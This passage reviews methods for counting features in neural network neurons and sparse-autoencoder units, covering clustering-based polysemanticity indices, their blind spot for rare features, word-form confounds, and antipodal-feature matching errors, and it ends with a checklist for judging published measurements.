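Like other measures based on top-activating examples, this index would often miss a rare second feature. In the earlier example with a ratio of 40 to 1, the rarer feature would supply an average of 1.2 of the top 50 patches, with a 29% chance of supplying none. Even one or two patches are unlikely to form a separate cluster. The null calibration doesn't help, because it concerns patches the method has already selected. The paper acknowledges that the method may miss features that produce only moderate activations. That problem is related, but it can occur even when features fire at equal rates.

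The same two researchers, Gupta and Kumar, later developed the Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index in *DPMI*. The index fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions without setting their number in advance, then combines the number of distributions with how much they differ. On a toy benchmark, it had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the true values and an AUROC of 0.877, and it outperformed seven other measures.

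The correlation was much lower, at 0.255, in a network trained on modular arithmetic, where a mathematical analysis of the neurons provided independent reference values. The p-value was below 10⁻⁸, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. But the index explains only about 6.5% of the variation in ranks, which is too little to decide whether a particular neuron is bisemantic.

Neither correlation shows whether the index would detect a rare second feature. In a sample of 2,000 firings at a ratio of 100 to 1, only about 20 come from the rarer feature, and the fitted mixture might absorb them into the larger component. If the mixture gives them their own component, the score need not be low, because two components can differ greatly even when one contains few firings. Testing the index on the same toy neuron at ratios of 1, 10 and 100 would show how often it detects the rarer feature.

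Some recent methods produce several descriptions per neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this for language models and scores how much the descriptions differ. It samples sentences from a range of activation levels, groups them into clusters and asks a language model to label each cluster. Sampling across levels helps with features that activate the neuron less strongly. But a rarer feature that makes up a small fraction of the firings at every level will also make up a small fraction of the sample. Once the feature has its own description, its firing rate no longer affects the comparison between descriptions.

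Choosing the number of clusters by hand can also hide a feature, because if the number is too low, the method may merge two clusters. *SPICE*, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, criticises earlier methods for using a fixed number. Choosing the number automatically removes that limit, but a cluster still needs enough examples to be recognisable.

Sampling more inputs and including more examples of rare features could reduce the problem for all four methods. But it is difficult to find more examples of an unknown feature, because there is no label to select them by. A low score from any of the methods is therefore weaker evidence that a neuron carries one feature than a high score is that it carries several.

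### When the shared feature is a word

Even with balanced examples, a neuron that responds to two meanings of a word may just be detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They used 407 ambiguous words and varied the word and the meaning separately. In every model, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. The influence of word form generally declined in later layers but did not disappear.

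Ait Hou and Hwa identified individual neurons that fire reliably for a particular word and more strongly for it than for other words. For each of these word detectors, they divided the difference between the average activations for the word's two meanings by their standard deviation. They counted a result below 0.5 as similar and one above 2 as clearly different. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the word detectors had similar activations for both meanings, and only 0.1% clearly distinguished them.

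The test weights both meanings equally, so a difference in how common they are does not directly bias it. But there are only about ten sentences per meaning on average, so the result is noisy. By a rough calculation, a neuron with no real difference between the meanings would fall below 0.5 only about 73% of the time. The true proportion of word detectors that ignore meaning may therefore be well above 67.3%.

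A neuron that responds to "bank" in both senses of the word may carry only one feature, the word form, in which case it isn't bisemantic. To correct for this, Ait Hou and Hwa subtract an estimate of the effect of word form from the polysemanticity scores of word detectors. In GPT-2, this reclassified an average of 10.4% of the neurons in each layer that were originally classified as polysemantic. The correction requires labelled meanings, so it isn't yet practical for ordinary text.

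Their evidence is less convincing for a sparse-autoencoder feature that they say represents word form. It responded to both meanings of 232 different words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature that fires for so many words cannot identify any particular one, so it may represent something more general.

A simple control is to use examples that do not share a word. If a neuron seems to carry both finance and rivers, one can test it on "lender" and "riverside" instead of two meanings of "bank". If it responds to neither, it more likely detects the word "bank" than the two topics.

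### When one autoencoder unit matches two features

Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder before counting them. Each autoencoder unit has a direction, used to reconstruct the layer's activations, and an encoder that determines when the unit fires. A common test compares the unit's direction with a feature's true direction. In July 2026, Bal showed that a unit can pass this test without ever firing for the feature.

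The study used a toy model with 32 features, 8 dimensions and a firing rate of 5%. The model represented 22 of the features and dropped the others. Bal then trained an autoencoder with 128 units, of which at most four could be active at a time, and matched features with units by absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical or exactly opposite. By this measure, the autoencoder recovered all 22 features.

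Two of the 22 matched units never fired in 500 samples containing their feature. One was unit 78, which matched feature 8 with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.9997. It also matched feature 1 and fired every time that feature was present. Features 1 and 8 were an antipodal pair in the toy model, and the unit pointed along feature 1 and away from feature 8. The encoder passed only positive values, so feature 8 could not activate the unit, and the other unit failed for the same reason.

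The effect on the feature count depends on the counting method. Unit 78 has two features if we count matches but one if we count activations. Suppose an autoencoder learns only one unit for each antipodal pair in a layer with two neurons and four features. If the two units are equally active, the entropy-based measure of superposition, ψ, is 1 instead of 2. The layer then appears to have no superposition, even though all four features fire equally often.

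Bal argues that better training can't remove this failure, because it follows from the geometry. That claim seems too strong, since 128 units leave room for a second unit pointing in the opposite direction. The matching procedure could hide such a unit if its direction were slightly less accurate. The result comes from a single training run on a small model, so it shows that the failure can occur, but not how common it is.

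Keeping the sign of the cosine similarity would have caught this error, because opposite directions would no longer count as a match. Recording how often the unit fires when the feature is present would also have caught it. Bal also found that forcing unit 78 to a negative value raised the model's output for feature 8, with little effect on other outputs. The unit's direction could therefore be used to change the feature, although its activation could not be used to detect it.

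### Judging a published measurement

These questions help in deciding how far to trust a reported count:

- Does the score use the average response per firing or the total over a dataset? If the paper gives firing rates and dataset shares, divide each share by its rate and rescale the results to add up to 1. Shares of 0.909 and 0.091 at rates of 0.10 and 0.01 become 0.5 and 0.5.
- How many firings lie behind the estimate for the rarest feature, and could sampling noise explain its response?
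- Would a feature that lowers the neuron's value appear in the count?
- When two networks have different scores, did the researchers measure both under the same firing rates?
- Did the validation compare neurons known to carry one feature with neurons known to carry two, and did it include unequal rates?
- Could a shared word or another simple property explain why the neuron responds to both groups of examples?
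- If an autoencoder supplied the features, does each unit fire when its supposed feature is present?
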